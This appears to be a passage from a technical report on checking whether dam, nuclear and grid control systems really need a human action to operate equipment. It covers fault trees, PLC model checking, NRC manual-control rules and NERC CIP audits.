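The stronger rule still allows a stale approval. If somebody presses the button in March and nothing moves, the controller could use that press in August. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes a related fault in a real design, where an operator could acknowledge an alarm before it occurred and the alarm then never came on. The reviewer might add a time limit, such as ten seconds between the press and the movement, or require the press to come after the request to open.

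### Fault trees and cut sets

Engineers commonly record a backward search as a fault tree. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how an analyst starts with an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards through its causes. The diagram joins causes with AND if all of them must occur, or with OR if any one is enough. For the audit, the top event is the spillway gate opening, even though the owner sometimes wants it to open.

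A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, but is no longer enough if any one of those events is removed. If a minimal cut set doesn't include the required human action, it describes a human-free route.

In the invented dam, current can reach the contactor's coil in three ways:

- (a) The selector switch is on LOCAL and a person holds the button.
- (b) The selector switch is on REMOTE and the controller commands the motor.
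- (c) A maintenance relay closes, which a workstation can command.

Let L and R stand for the two selector positions, P for the person holding the button, C for the controller's command and W for the workstation's command to the relay. The motor runs if

(L and P) or (R and C) or W.

To check for human-free routes, the reviewer sets P to false and sees whether the motor can still run. The first term disappears, but "(R and C) or W" remains, so routes (b) and (c) are both human-free. Somebody turned the selector to REMOTE, possibly years ago, but that one action allows any number of openings. The maintenance relay doesn't depend on the selector, so an operator who turned the selector to LOCAL to keep the computers out would still leave the workstation connected.

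A designer could fix this by moving the button out of branch (a) and into the common supply that feeds all three branches. The motor then runs if

P and (L or (R and C) or W).

| Branch | Minimal cut set in the original circuit | Minimal cut set with the button in the common supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Local | LOCAL, button held | LOCAL, button held |
| (b) Remote | REMOTE, controller command | REMOTE, controller command, button held |
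| (c) Maintenance | Workstation command | Workstation command, button held |

Every combination now includes the button, and setting P to false stops the motor. But the owner loses remote operation, so somebody has to be at the dam during a storm.

The new circuit still fails the rule about fresh presses. While a person holds the button, the controller could stop and restart the motor several times. If she taped the button down, the controller could keep doing this for months. The designer could add a relay that drops out at the end of each run and that only a new press can reset.

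The reviewer also has to confirm that every route to the gate depends on the common supply. If the maintenance relay draws its power from a separate test supply, the formula becomes "(P and (L or (R and C))) or W", and the workstation can open the spillway gate as before. A simplified diagram might not show the separate supply.

Component faults add cut sets. If the button's contacts stick closed, the controller's command alone is enough to run the motor in REMOTE. If the contactor jams closed, the motor can run whether or not anyone presses the button. The reviewer has to decide whether the owner's claim covers faults like these.

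### Why long routes still count

The spillway circuit is small enough to analyse on paper, but real systems can be far larger. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020) reports 15,234 minimal cut sets for hardware failures alone in a model of a digital reactor trip (shutdown) system. To keep the results manageable, the analysts also produced lists limited to combinations of six or fewer events.

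*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) likewise treats the shortest combinations as the critical points in a design. This is reasonable for random failures but not for this audit because, as with inhibits, one program may be able to send every command in the right order. The reviewer should instead sort all the combinations, long and short, by whether they include the human action.

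The events in a cut set, like inhibits, can share one cause. Carrone's *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which had two guidance units with identical hardware and software. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because of the same error in converting a number, and the rocket broke up. Two spillway controllers running the same program would have the same weakness.

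### Checking every state of a program

So far we have treated "the controller commands the motor" as a single event. If the owner relies on software to wait for a person's approval, the reviewer has to know whether the program can ever turn on its output without that approval. Testing can't settle this for a sizable program. Carrone notes that software doesn't wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in specification and design, and that testing it enough to become highly confident in it would take impractically long.

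Model checking is a more thorough method. An engineer translates the program into a mathematical model and states a property that should always hold, such as "the motor output is never on without a fresh approval". Software then checks whether the property holds in every state the model can reach. If it doesn't, the software produces a counterexample, a step-by-step sequence of inputs that leads to the violation. The auditor can treat this sequence as a candidate route to the equipment that requires no human action.

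PLCs suit this method because they work in a fixed cycle. A PLC copies all its inputs, runs the program on that copy, sends the results to its outputs and starts again, usually every 1 to 100 milliseconds (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+*). The checking software lets the inputs take any values at the start of each cycle and examines what the program could do.

One of the best published cases comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) checked parts of the system that keeps people away from the beam of the SPS, a CERN accelerator. They used PLCverif, a CERN tool that automatically translates PLC programs into models.

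One function in that system determines whether the doors, emergency handles and access points in a zone are safe. It's equivalent to about 700 lines of code, and its inputs and settings have about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ possible combinations. PLCverif completed 16 checks on it in 41 seconds and found no violation. It can work this fast because it analyzes whole sets of values at once instead of trying each combination separately.

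A second function, of about 1,200 lines, controls the change between running the beam and letting people in. The team found two problems in it:

- The written rule for switching to beam mode, which involves push-buttons and keys, had left out a variable. The check took 93 seconds.
- The program itself had an error in the conditions for releasing an access key. That check took 147 seconds, and the engineers corrected the program before the system went into service.

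The tool could not handle some other functions because they had too many combinations, a common problem called state-space explosion. The results therefore support claims about particular functions but not the whole protection system.

### A missing acknowledgement

An example even closer to the audit comes from the work in Finland, where VTT, a state-owned research company, used model checking on control logic for nuclear plants and found 57 design issues between 2008 and 2019. Pakonen and colleagues report that 21 of these could make equipment operate when it shouldn't, although most of the designs had already been through more conventional checks.

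In one of the 21, the logic was supposed to set a permissive, a signal that allows another function to operate, only after an operator's acknowledgement. But if the plant conditions for the permissive already held when the system started up, the logic set it without the acknowledgement. The model had only 27 function blocks, the basic units of such a diagram, and the check took 0.6 seconds. Maintenance staff could also set a permissive by hand, whatever the state of the plant.

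Several of the other faults involved memory. In one design, two signals had to be active together to start the equipment, but the logic could store the first signal and fail to clear it, so the second signal alone could start the equipment later. The same fault could occur at the dam if an approval stays in memory after the opening it was given for. All 21 designs contained a memory element, a delay or both, which suggests a reviewer should look at those parts early.

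Pakonen and colleagues caution that some of the issues may be theoretical, because safeguards elsewhere in the plant could prevent any harm. Those safeguards matter a great deal for safety, but less for a claim that the logic requires an acknowledgement, since a counterexample disproves that claim even if the consequences are harmless.

### Limits of a program check

Some checks cover only a limited number of cycles. If the PLC completes a cycle every 10 milliseconds, a timer set to open the spillway gate after 30 days will open it after about 259 million cycles, so a check of the first thousand cycles would miss it.

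A method called k-induction can cover all cycles. It first shows that the property holds for the first k cycles, and then that any k good cycles in a row must lead to another good one. For the program with the 30-day timer, the second step fails, because the good cycles just before the timer runs out lead to a bad one.

Dantas and colleagues criticise PLCverif because its main method checks only a limited number of cycles and it can't read ladder diagrams. Their own tool uses k-induction and reads several PLC languages, including ladder diagrams, but it doesn't yet support ladder programs that use arrays or non-integer numbers, or that are made up of several units. They evaluated it on 18 benchmark programs, so it is less clear how it would perform on a large plant.

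A reviewer may also be unable to see all the code. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how a CERN team checked a program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program keeps people out of areas with dangerous radiation, and it used ready-made Siemens blocks whose code Siemens hides. The team read the manual, ran the blocks in a simulator and wrote substitutes that gave the same outputs. One substitute was about 100 lines long, and the team compared it with the original over six sequences of 25 cycles. The two could still have behaved differently in situations the team didn't test.

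The GSI case is an encouraging precedent for outside audits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe it was the first time one organisation had trusted another to formally verify a complete safety-critical PLC project. CERN's experience across several projects suggests that the reviewer will spend much of her time on the wording of the claim. The most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement rather than a bug, and the specifications sometimes didn't cover what should happen if hardware failed.

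Even a complete proof about the program does not cover the wiring. The proof may show that the motor output depends on a model input called "button", but the PLC detects only a voltage on a terminal, which could come from the button, a jumper wire or the output of another PLC. Pakonen and colleagues say their method checks how the function blocks connect in the diagram, but not whether the compiled program matches the diagram. An analyst can also make one mistake in the model and another in the property being checked that hide each other.

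### When every component works correctly

Fault trees were designed for failures, so an analyst who thinks only about broken parts may miss a route in which everything works. For example, a false water-level reading could lead a healthy PLC to open the spillway gate exactly as its program requires. ("Healthy" here means only that the PLC has no fault.)

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. Analysts draw every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it sends and the information it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. Then they look for causes. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* divides these into unsafe behaviour by the controller and inadequate feedback or other inputs. It adds the dangerous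 commands to a fault tree, so they appear in the cut sets along with the hardware failures.

At the dam, an STPA diagram might include a flood-forecasting program that sends the PLC a target water level twice a day. In REMOTE, a low enough target would make the PLC open the spillway gate, but perhaps nobody there thinks of the program as a spillway control, because it never sends an "open" command. The reviewer could also have found this route by tracing the PLC's stored values backwards. STPA gives her another chance to notice it, but only if somebody knows that the forecasting program exists.

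### The chance of missing one

All of these methods leave some chance of missing a route. If a facility has 12 routes and the reviewer finds each one independently with probability 0.95, she finds all of them with probability 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so she would miss at least one route in almost half of such facilities. To have a 95% chance of finding all 12, she would need to find each one with probability of about 0.996.

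A second reviewer could help a lot. If both worked independently and each found a given route 95% of the time, they would both miss it only once in 400 cases, and together they would find all 12 routes with probability 0.97. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because they might read the same drawings, interview the same engineers and share the same ideas about what is plausible. NASA warns that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

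Reducing the number of routes is usually more effective. With three routes instead of 12, the first reviewer's chance of finding them all rises to 0.86. Hardwired logic also removes routes, because a relay circuit has no network address and no stored program for a supplier to replace.

The position of the human action also affects how much the reviewer has to search. If the button is in the common supply, she doesn't need to find every program that can command the motor, because none of them can energise the coil while the button is open. She can concentrate on the button, the coil, the motor, the brake and anything that could bypass the button. This is much less work than examining the control centre and all of its suppliers, and she wouldn't need to repeat the review for new software there unless it came with a new physical connection. If the approval were built into the control-centre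 software instead, she would still have to do almost the whole search.

A model of any size contains only what somebody put into it. If an electrician ran a temporary wire around the button ten years ago and never recorded it, the fault tree will have no branch for that wire and the model checker will find no counterexample. The proof would be correct for the circuit in the drawings, but somebody would still have to compare the drawings with the installed equipment.

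## What do nuclear power regulators check about manual control?

Nuclear power stations probably have the most closely reviewed control systems of any civilian plant, so their regulators are a good place to look for an existing audit of this kind. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both reactors and the people who operate them. Its design rules require that operators be able to start the safety systems by hand, and its operating rules allow only licensed people to operate the reactor's controls. An owner could comply with all of these rules even if the reactor's equipment would run well with nobody at the controls.

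### Starting the safety systems by hand

A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits. If a measurement passes its limit, the system may start emergency cooling or trip the reactor, which means dropping the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction.

The main US design standard for these systems is IEEE 603-1991, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. NRC regulations require it for any reactor whose developer applied after 13 May 1999. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021) sets out the alternatives for older reactors. If the construction permit dates from between 1971 and May 1999, the owner may instead follow a predecessor standard from 1968 or 1971. Owners with earlier permits may keep to the terms of the plant's licence. Nearly all the US reactors now running have one of these alternatives,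 so a reviewer must first find out which rules a plant follows.

Clause 6.2 of IEEE 603 requires that operators be able to manually start, from the control room, each protective action that the system also starts automatically. This should take few separate movements and depend on as little equipment as possible. Clause 7.2 covers manual control of individual components, such as a switch for one cooling valve. The switch must not defeat the other requirements, so its wiring can't create a single fault that would disable emergency cooling altogether.

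Let A stand for the automatic signal and M for the operator's switch. The reactor trips if

A or M.

A reviewer can apply the test from the spillway example by setting M to false. The automatic signal still trips the reactor, so the switch is a human override.

Letting either the automatic or the manual signal trip the reactor makes a failed shutdown much less likely than requiring both. Suppose the automatic part fails to respond once in 10,000 demands and the operator fails once in 10, which is HSE's figure for a well-designed system. If the failures are independent and either signal is enough, the reactor fails to trip once in 100,000 demands. If a trip needed both signals, it would fail about once in 10. Requiring a human action before an emergency shutdown would therefore be dangerous, and the NRC isn't asking for that.

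Under clause 5.2 of the standard, a protective action must run to completion once it has started, and returning the system to normal afterwards must require deliberate operator action. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, a trip cuts the power to the magnetic latches that hold up the rods. Somebody then has to reset the system and close the trip breakers before the drives can lift the rods again. This works in much the same way as the substation breaker that opens by itself and needs a key to close, so the reset is the most promising place in a reactor to look for a human gate. But the clause doesn't specify how the operator's action reaches the equipment, and if she resets the system by clicking on a screen, another program might be able to send the same message.

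### Manual controls that survive a software fault

Safety systems come in duplicate sets, called divisions, so that one broken part can't disable them all. But divisions that run the same program can all fail together, as the two guidance units on the Ariane 5 did. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC accepts that, apart from a few very simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital system that contains software or predict all the ways it might fail. Its reviewers therefore assume that a common-cause failure happens and look at what would still work.

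Two guidance documents cover the operator's role. Regulatory Guide 1.62, last revised in 2010 as far as the NRC's published guides show, describes an acceptable way to provide manual initiation. It covers manual initiation of safety systems that normally start automatically, and manual initiation as a diverse method, meaning one different enough from the automatic method that a single defect is unlikely to disable both. Branch Technical Position 7-19 describes how NRC staff should review an applicant's defences against common-cause failure. Its ninth revision, from 2024, follows a policy that the NRC's commissioners approved in May 2023.

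The fourth point of that policy calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it. Operators could then start the critical safety functions and see whether they were working, even if a software fault had disabled every division. An applicant may propose another approach if it provides comparable safety. The simplest way to comply is a hardwired switch that connects to the circuit downstream of the computers, close to the pump or breaker.

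In an audit of human control, such a switch is strong evidence that a person can act when the software fails, but it is no evidence that the software can't act without the person.

The NRC's reviewers look at equipment that starts without a valid reason, which they call spurious operation. They treat the false start as the beginning of an accident and check that the plant can cope. The NRC also accepts that control rods might move when nobody wanted them to, so its General Design Criterion 25 requires the fuel to stay within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control the reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of rods.

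An auditor checking whether a human action is required would count the same event as evidence that it isn't. She can still use the safety analysis, because some of the spurious operations it lists are ways the plant's own engineers have found for equipment to operate without a human. The lists won't be complete for her purpose, because the engineers were looking for faults that could hurt the public, and an automatic start-up that went smoothly would not be one of them.

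### When two commands disagree

One valve may simultaneously receive commands from an automatic protection system, a hardwired switch and the plant's everyday control computers. A component called priority logic decides which command the valve follows. It usually sits next to the actuator, after all the other electronics, so it's one of the few places where a reviewer can see every intended command arrive.

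NuScale Power's small reactor, whose design the NRC first certified in 2023, is a good example. NuScale's safety analysis report describes a priority circuit made of discrete logic, meaning fixed electronic parts that run no software. It accepts three kinds of command:

- Automatic safety commands come from the digital protection system.
- Manual safety commands come from hardwired switches in the control room.
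- Ordinary commands come from the plant's everyday control system, which is also digital.

Any safety command overrides an ordinary one. Automatic and manual safety commands don't conflict, because both move the equipment to the same safe position and either is enough. If an operator tries to move a valve away from that position through the ordinary control system, the automatic signal takes priority. The exceptions are a few override switches meant for rare emergencies.

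The ordinary control system can move safety equipment only when no safety command is present and an operator has turned on a switch labelled "enable nonsafety control". This switch is the closest the design comes to requiring a human action, but it has the same weakness as the selector switch at the dam. Once it is on, any number of commands can follow, and the priority circuit cannot detect whether each one came from an operator at a screen or from an automatic sequence.

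Under DI&C-ISG-04, the NRC's interim guidance on digital communications, reviewers should check the priority logic that ranks commands to a component. Commands that put the component in its safe state must have the highest priority, and the applicant must explain how the rest are ranked. A module that combines the digital system's commands with diverse backup commands should keep working whatever state the digital system is in. If the applicant relies on complete testing of the module, the tests must cover every combination of inputs and every possible sequence of the module's internal states.

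Complete testing is realistic only because these modules are so simple. A module with five on/off inputs and one stored bit has 64 combinations of input and state (2⁶), which a technician could check in an afternoon. The access-safety function at CERN is too complex to test completely.

An auditor of human control would also need to check whether any wire reaches the valve without passing through the module, whether anyone can change the ranking without opening the cabinet, and what happens when the winning command ends. If an operator holds a valve shut while the control computer keeps sending "open", the valve may open as soon as she lets go, in which case her switch only postpones the automatic action.

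### Rules about who may touch the controls

The best-known human requirements for US reactors are in section 50.54 of the NRC's main licensing rules, which the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* reproduces (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). Three paragraphs matter most here:

- Paragraph (i) forbids the owner to let anyone manipulate the controls without an operator's or senior operator's licence, apart from exceptions such as supervised trainees.
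- Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. People may operate it only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is at the controls.
- Paragraph (m) sets the size of the crew. A site with one reactor, running, needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

The eCFR defines "controls" narrowly, as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level, such as the switches that move the rods. A steam valve falls under paragraph (j) because it affects power indirectly. Opening it can cool the water returning to a pressurised-water reactor, which raises the power, so a technician in the turbine hall needs consent from an operator in the control room.

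All of these are duties of the owner, and they concern people. Paragraph (i) restricts "anyone" without a licence, which doesn't cover an automatic rod controller. Many pressurised-water reactors have one, which moves the rods in and out to hold the coolant at the right temperature while a licensed operator sits nearby. In this report's terms, paragraph (m) is a staffing rule, while (i) and (j) limit who may operate the equipment if it is operated by hand.

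The operating rules limit some kinds of automation. In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as those from a grid operator's computer. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that section 50.54 doesn't currently allow this. An owner who connected the grid operator's computer to the rod drives would therefore be breaking the law, but the rule doesn't require hardware that would block the connection.

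The NRC's routine inspection programme doesn't appear to test whether the equipment enforces these rules. The agency's resident inspectors at operating plants observe the control room, check that the crew is complete, watch operators handle simulated emergencies and review the owner's periodic tests of safety equipment. These checks can show that licensed people are present and competent, and that the equipment responds to them.

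To test enforcement, the inspectors would have to run a negative test, in which they withhold the human action and check that the operation does not happen. For example, they could have the licensed operator stand back from the panel while an engineer tried to move a control rod from a maintenance computer. No owner would want to try this on a reactor at power, but it might be possible during a shutdown.

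Cybersecurity inspections come closer, since they cover barriers against unauthorised commands, and some plants have had network connections that nobody expected. But these inspections focus on intruders, and an automatic sequence that the owner installed on purpose would count as authorised.

### What the reviewers look at

NRC guidance from 2010 and 2011 told staff to review the applicant's design process and its outputs rather than carry out an independent design review. The reviewers read the requirements, plans, analyses and test reports, and judge whether a competent organisation produced them properly.

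The NRC still seems to focus on evaluating the applicant's own assessment, which it gives as the purpose of its 2021 guidance. A dispute over the next revision is more revealing. The draft covered applicants who wanted to use alternatives to the usual diverse backups. If such an applicant relied on a hazard analysis, the draft called for someone to confirm "independently that the analysis is correct and complete". The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected that this went beyond the normal standard of reasonable assurance and that the draft didn't specify who would do the confirming. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff partly agreed and revised the passage. They kept the principle that an applicant with less diversity needs a better justification, such as grounds for confidence that the design is complete and correct. But they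 describe the reviewer's job as verifying that the application contains that justification.

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for the Long Mott Generating Station follows the same pattern. Long Mott Energy wants to build the plant in Texas with four gas-cooled reactors. The evaluation is based on information the company submitted up to September 2026. The design is still preliminary, and the staff found reasonable assurance that the final design will conform to its design basis.

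Besides reading the submitted papers, the reviewers audit the supplier's files, sometimes with what they call a thread audit. They pick one requirement and trace it through the design documents, the program and the test results to see whether it is preserved at each stage. This is probably the NRC technique that an auditor of human control could borrow most directly. She would trace the requirement that "the rods stay down until an operator resets the trip."

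The supplier then runs a factory acceptance test on the complete system, using simulated signals in place of the reactor. After delivery, the owner repeats many of the checks on site. Until 2018, NRC staff normally waited for the factory test results before approving a major digital upgrade. Guidance from that year added a faster route that lets the NRC approve the design and end its licence review before the supplier has finished building and testing the system. The owner commits to a plan for overseeing the supplier, and NRC inspectors check the later work. This route saves owners from paying for a system that the NRC then rejects.

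The licences for many new reactors list inspections, tests and analyses that the owner must complete before loading fuel. In a typical test of manual control, staff operate a valve from the control room and check that it moves. This tests the real valve and wiring, which a paper review cannot do. To find out whether moving the valve requires a human action, staff would also have to let the computers try to move it while nobody touches the switch.

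Some changes never reach these reviewers, because an owner can modify a plant without a licence amendment if the change meets certain criteria in section 50.59 of the regulations. Branch Technical Position 7-19 doesn't apply to these modifications. The owner keeps records of them, and inspectors check a sample.

### Reactors that don't rely on their operators

The rules in section 50.54 assume a large plant with many people in the control room. Developers of small advanced reactors want fewer operators, and some want them to work elsewhere. The NRC responded with Part 53, an optional new set of licensing rules. It published the final version on 30 March 2026, effective 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026).

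The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines two classes of plant under Part 53. A self-reliant-mitigation facility can handle accidents without human help, and every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria that a plant must satisfy to qualify as self-reliant. Among other things, the plant must meet its safety limits without counting on any human action, and credible human mistakes must not be able to disable the features it relies on.

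For these plants, the NRC examines whether people are necessary, and the owner passes by showing that they aren't. The finding covers only accidents, so a reactor that passes might still need someone to start it up. The criteria neither require nor prohibit a manual start.

The NRC was fairly strict about when a plant qualifies as not relying on human action. One commenter on the draft wanted owners to be able to qualify by relying on "digital software/controls". The NRC (2026) refused because it wanted highly robust protection against human error, such as inherent features of the design. Another commenter proposed that a plant should have to manage without an operator for a set period, and suggested both seven days and 72 hours. The agency rejected a set period as arbitrary. The plant has to reach a defined safe end state with no credited human action, however long that takes.

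A commenter complained that the draft ignored how automated future reactors would be. The NRC replied that the degree of autonomy matters less than whether the plant relies on the operator for safe operation. A highly automated plant may still depend on a person in one rare emergency, and a plant with few computers may be safe without an operator because its core cools by natural circulation.

Part 53 keeps several requirements for people:

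| Requirement in Part 53 | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only licensed people may manipulate the controls | Rule about authorised people | Automatic systems may also move the rods |
| Licensed operators must be able to start an immediate shutdown from their location | Human override | Where that location is |
| The owner must keep to a staffing plan that the NRC has approved | Staffing rule | The plan varies with the design |
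| A licensed person must directly supervise changes to the core | Staffing rule | Exempts refuelling at power in reactors built for it |

The shutdown requirement originally covered only the self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at the other class might also work off site, and that a designer could leave out their shutdown control if automation already handled the reaction safely. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both classes, deliberately adding a human override for reactors that might shut down well without one.

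Operators at self-reliant plants hold a general licence, which the rule grants to anyone who completes an approved training programme and holds the job. The owner reports their names to the NRC once a year. These operators face lighter medical requirements than other reactor operators because the NRC doesn't expect them to have a role in safety functions. The NRC says these plants "may or may not be continuously staffed", but the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough licensed operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually. Together, these imply that someone must always monitor a fuelled reactor, but perhaps from off site.

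Each applicant must also submit a function allocation, which describes which safety functions the design assigns to people, to automation and to physical features such as natural cooling. An auditor should ask for it early, since it may be the only official record of the role the designers intended people to have. It need not cover operations that have no safety function, so it could omit a requirement for a human action to start the reactor.

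Part 53 allows the most automation in load following. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* permits load following if an automatic protection system with cautious limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. Any one of these is enough, so the refusal can be entirely automatic. During load following, the rule also waives its usual requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant while other equipment changes the reactor's power. An outside signal could then legally raise and lower a reactor's output all day without a human action for each change.

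Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. The test shows that a reactor's power can be raised and lowered without anyone operating a switch by hand. Purdue's reactor is a small research reactor, though, so the test doesn't establish that a commercial plant could do the same safely.

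Another proposal, Part 57, would cover microreactors and other designs with similarly low risks. The NRC says it would let applicants include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The NRC sought public comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects, until 15 June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

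No microreactor application appears to have tested the new operator rules yet. The construction permit application for Long Mott, a larger plant, used the older Part 50, which may also change. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a proposed overhaul of the agency's licensing and oversight regulations, so an inspector who relies on section 50.54 should check the wording in force when she visits.

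## Would a NERC CIP audit notice that the operator is unnecessary?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the transmission grid and most large non-nuclear power stations. Its mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, known as NERC CIP, protect the grid's control computers against attack. The auditors who enforce them probably wouldn't notice an operator whose job the equipment could do alone, even though they collect detailed inventories of those computers and can visit the sites. The standards are meant to keep out unauthorised people and programs, so an owner who replaces an operator with approved software may break none of them.

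### Who writes the standards and who audits them

NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them. According to an order on one of the standards in the Federal Register (2026), Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC certify an organisation to develop mandatory standards, and FERC chose NERC. Either can enforce a standard once FERC has approved it.

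NERC delegates most audits to six regional bodies. FERC has also led some audits every year since fiscal year 2016, and its staff publish an anonymized summary. The 2025 edition, *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, notes that the standards cover the "bulk electric system", which generally means equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or higher.

That threshold probably excludes the substation breaker from the earlier examples, because a line that supplies a few thousand homes usually runs at a lower voltage. It would also exclude most of the restoration software that DTE is installing on its feeders. So for this section, suppose the breaker is in a 500-kilovolt transmission substation, where the CIP standards do apply.

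### The 15-minute test

CIP-002 requires owners to identify the devices that matter to the grid. Under NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), a programmable electronic device counts if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. The 15 minutes start when the device misoperates or fails to operate on demand, so a device still counts if a malicious program on it would wait six months before opening a breaker. Owners must ignore redundancy, so they can't leave out a PLC just because a second one could take over.

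Owners group these devices into systems and rate each system as high, medium or low impact. The high rating is mainly for the largest control centres. A PLC that controls a breaker at 500 kilovolts would belong to a medium-impact system. Most systems are low impact and have fewer requirements.

The test is about harm, so a device gets the same rating whether a person or a program normally operates it. The test also leaves out some of the equipment that an inspector of human gates would most want to see. For example, a key switch isn't programmable, so the owner doesn't have to list it, even if it is the only thing that stops the PLC from closing the breaker.

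The CIP files may also omit slow operations. Suppose a coal plant keeps eight hours of fuel in its bunkers. If the computer that runs the conveyors fails, the generators keep going until the bunkers are empty, so the owner could reasonably decide that the computer doesn't meet the 15-minute test. The CIP files would then probably contain little about fuel supply, which is the kind of work that might still depend on people.

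### The standards that matter here

Besides CIP-002, five standards bear on whether a command needs a person:

- CIP-005 covers the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a protected network. The owner must give a reason for each connection it permits across the boundary and block everything else. The standard also has rules for remote access.
- CIP-006 covers physical access. Owners must restrict who can enter the places that hold important devices and keep a log of entries.
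- CIP-007 covers the security of each system. Owners must disable network ports they don't need, install security patches, check the identity of users and log successful and failed logins.
- CIP-010 covers changes. For each device or group of devices, the owner records a baseline of the operating system or firmware, the commercial and custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. Somebody has to authorise any change to the baseline.
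- CIP-015 covers monitoring of traffic inside the perimeter, so that an owner can detect an intruder who has already got in. FERC approved its second version on 10 August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, a post by a consultancy that advises utilities. Owners have to comply in phases.

All of this makes an unauthorised command less likely to reach the breaker. But an owner could comply with all six standards and still let its own software close the breaker without an operator.

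Restoration software can stop requiring a human action without any change to its CIP-010 baseline. For example, a switch from Manual Mode to Auto Mode changes a setting but need not change any software version, port or patch in the baseline. Owners might also disagree about whether the program in a PLC counts as custom software. If an owner leaves it out, an engineer could remove an approval step from the program without changing the baseline.

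### How an audit proceeds

Regional auditors use a common spreadsheet to request evidence, and NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose the auditors are examining a utility with 400 listed devices.

The auditors start with Level 1 requests. The utility fills in inventories of its sites, devices, network and physical boundaries, staff with access and recent purchases. It also sends its written programmes and procedures, such as its process for approving a software change.

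The auditors then choose samples from the inventories, perhaps 30 devices, a few employees and some dates. In Level 2 requests, they ask for detailed evidence about those items, such as the baseline of a particular server or the access records for a particular day.

One Level 1 request could be especially useful for finding missing routes because it covers devices that the owner considered under CIP-002 but decided not to list. The owner may answer by explaining its reasoning. The conveyor computer at the coal plant might appear in that answer. However, a device list is optional for low-impact systems, so an auditor may have no inventory of them.

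In their 2025 audits, FERC staff also interviewed the owners' experts, watched employees demonstrate their procedures and inspected several sites, where they observed devices working. An auditor in a control room might well see software restore a line by itself. But if the owner had authorised the software and secured it properly, the auditor would have no violation to report. FERC staff could still comment on the automation, because they can make voluntary recommendations about practices that the standards don't require.

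### What the device inventory records

The main device inventory has 31 fields. They fall into the following groups:

| Group | Fields | Use in an audit of human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and responsibility | Device ID, manufacturer, model, operating system or firmware, responsible company, regional body, the company's registered functions | Finding the device and its manual |
| Classification | Type of asset, impact rating, system, site, link to a control centre, device function, description of any "other" function | Finding PLCs, relays and operator workstations |
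| Virtual machines (for future use) | Whether the device is virtual, its host, what the host runs, whether it controls access to a perimeter | Finding software that shares a computer |
| Connectivity | Routable network connection, routable connection from outside the perimeter, IP addresses, dial-up, interactive remote access, vendor remote access, use as an intermediate system | Finding possible routes for a command |
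| Boundaries | Electronic perimeter, physical perimeter | Finding the barriers around the device |
| Dates | When the device came under the standards, when it left them | Finding recent changes |
| Compliance record | Open enforcement actions or self-reports, approved technical exceptions | Finding known weaknesses |

None of these fields records whether a command needs a person. "Device function" comes closest, because one of its options is an operator's workstation. The auditor can see from this where an operator could act, but another computer might be able to send the same command.

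The other inventories have the same limitation. The personnel inventory shows who had permission to enter a site or log in, and the physical inventory lists doors and their locks, but neither shows whether a breaker that someone has permission to close can also close without her.

Suppose the utility has two PLCs of the same model in neighbouring substations. The first PLC's output passes through a spring-return key switch before reaching its breaker's closing coil, while the second PLC's output goes straight to its breaker's coil. Apart from names, addresses and dates, their inventory entries could be identical, although only the first breaker might have a human gate.

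The spreadsheet also contains the individual evidence requests, most of which relate to a particular requirement in a standard. An auditor could probably ask a follow-up question about the key switch, but she would need a requirement to count its absence as a failure.

### What a sample of 30 can miss

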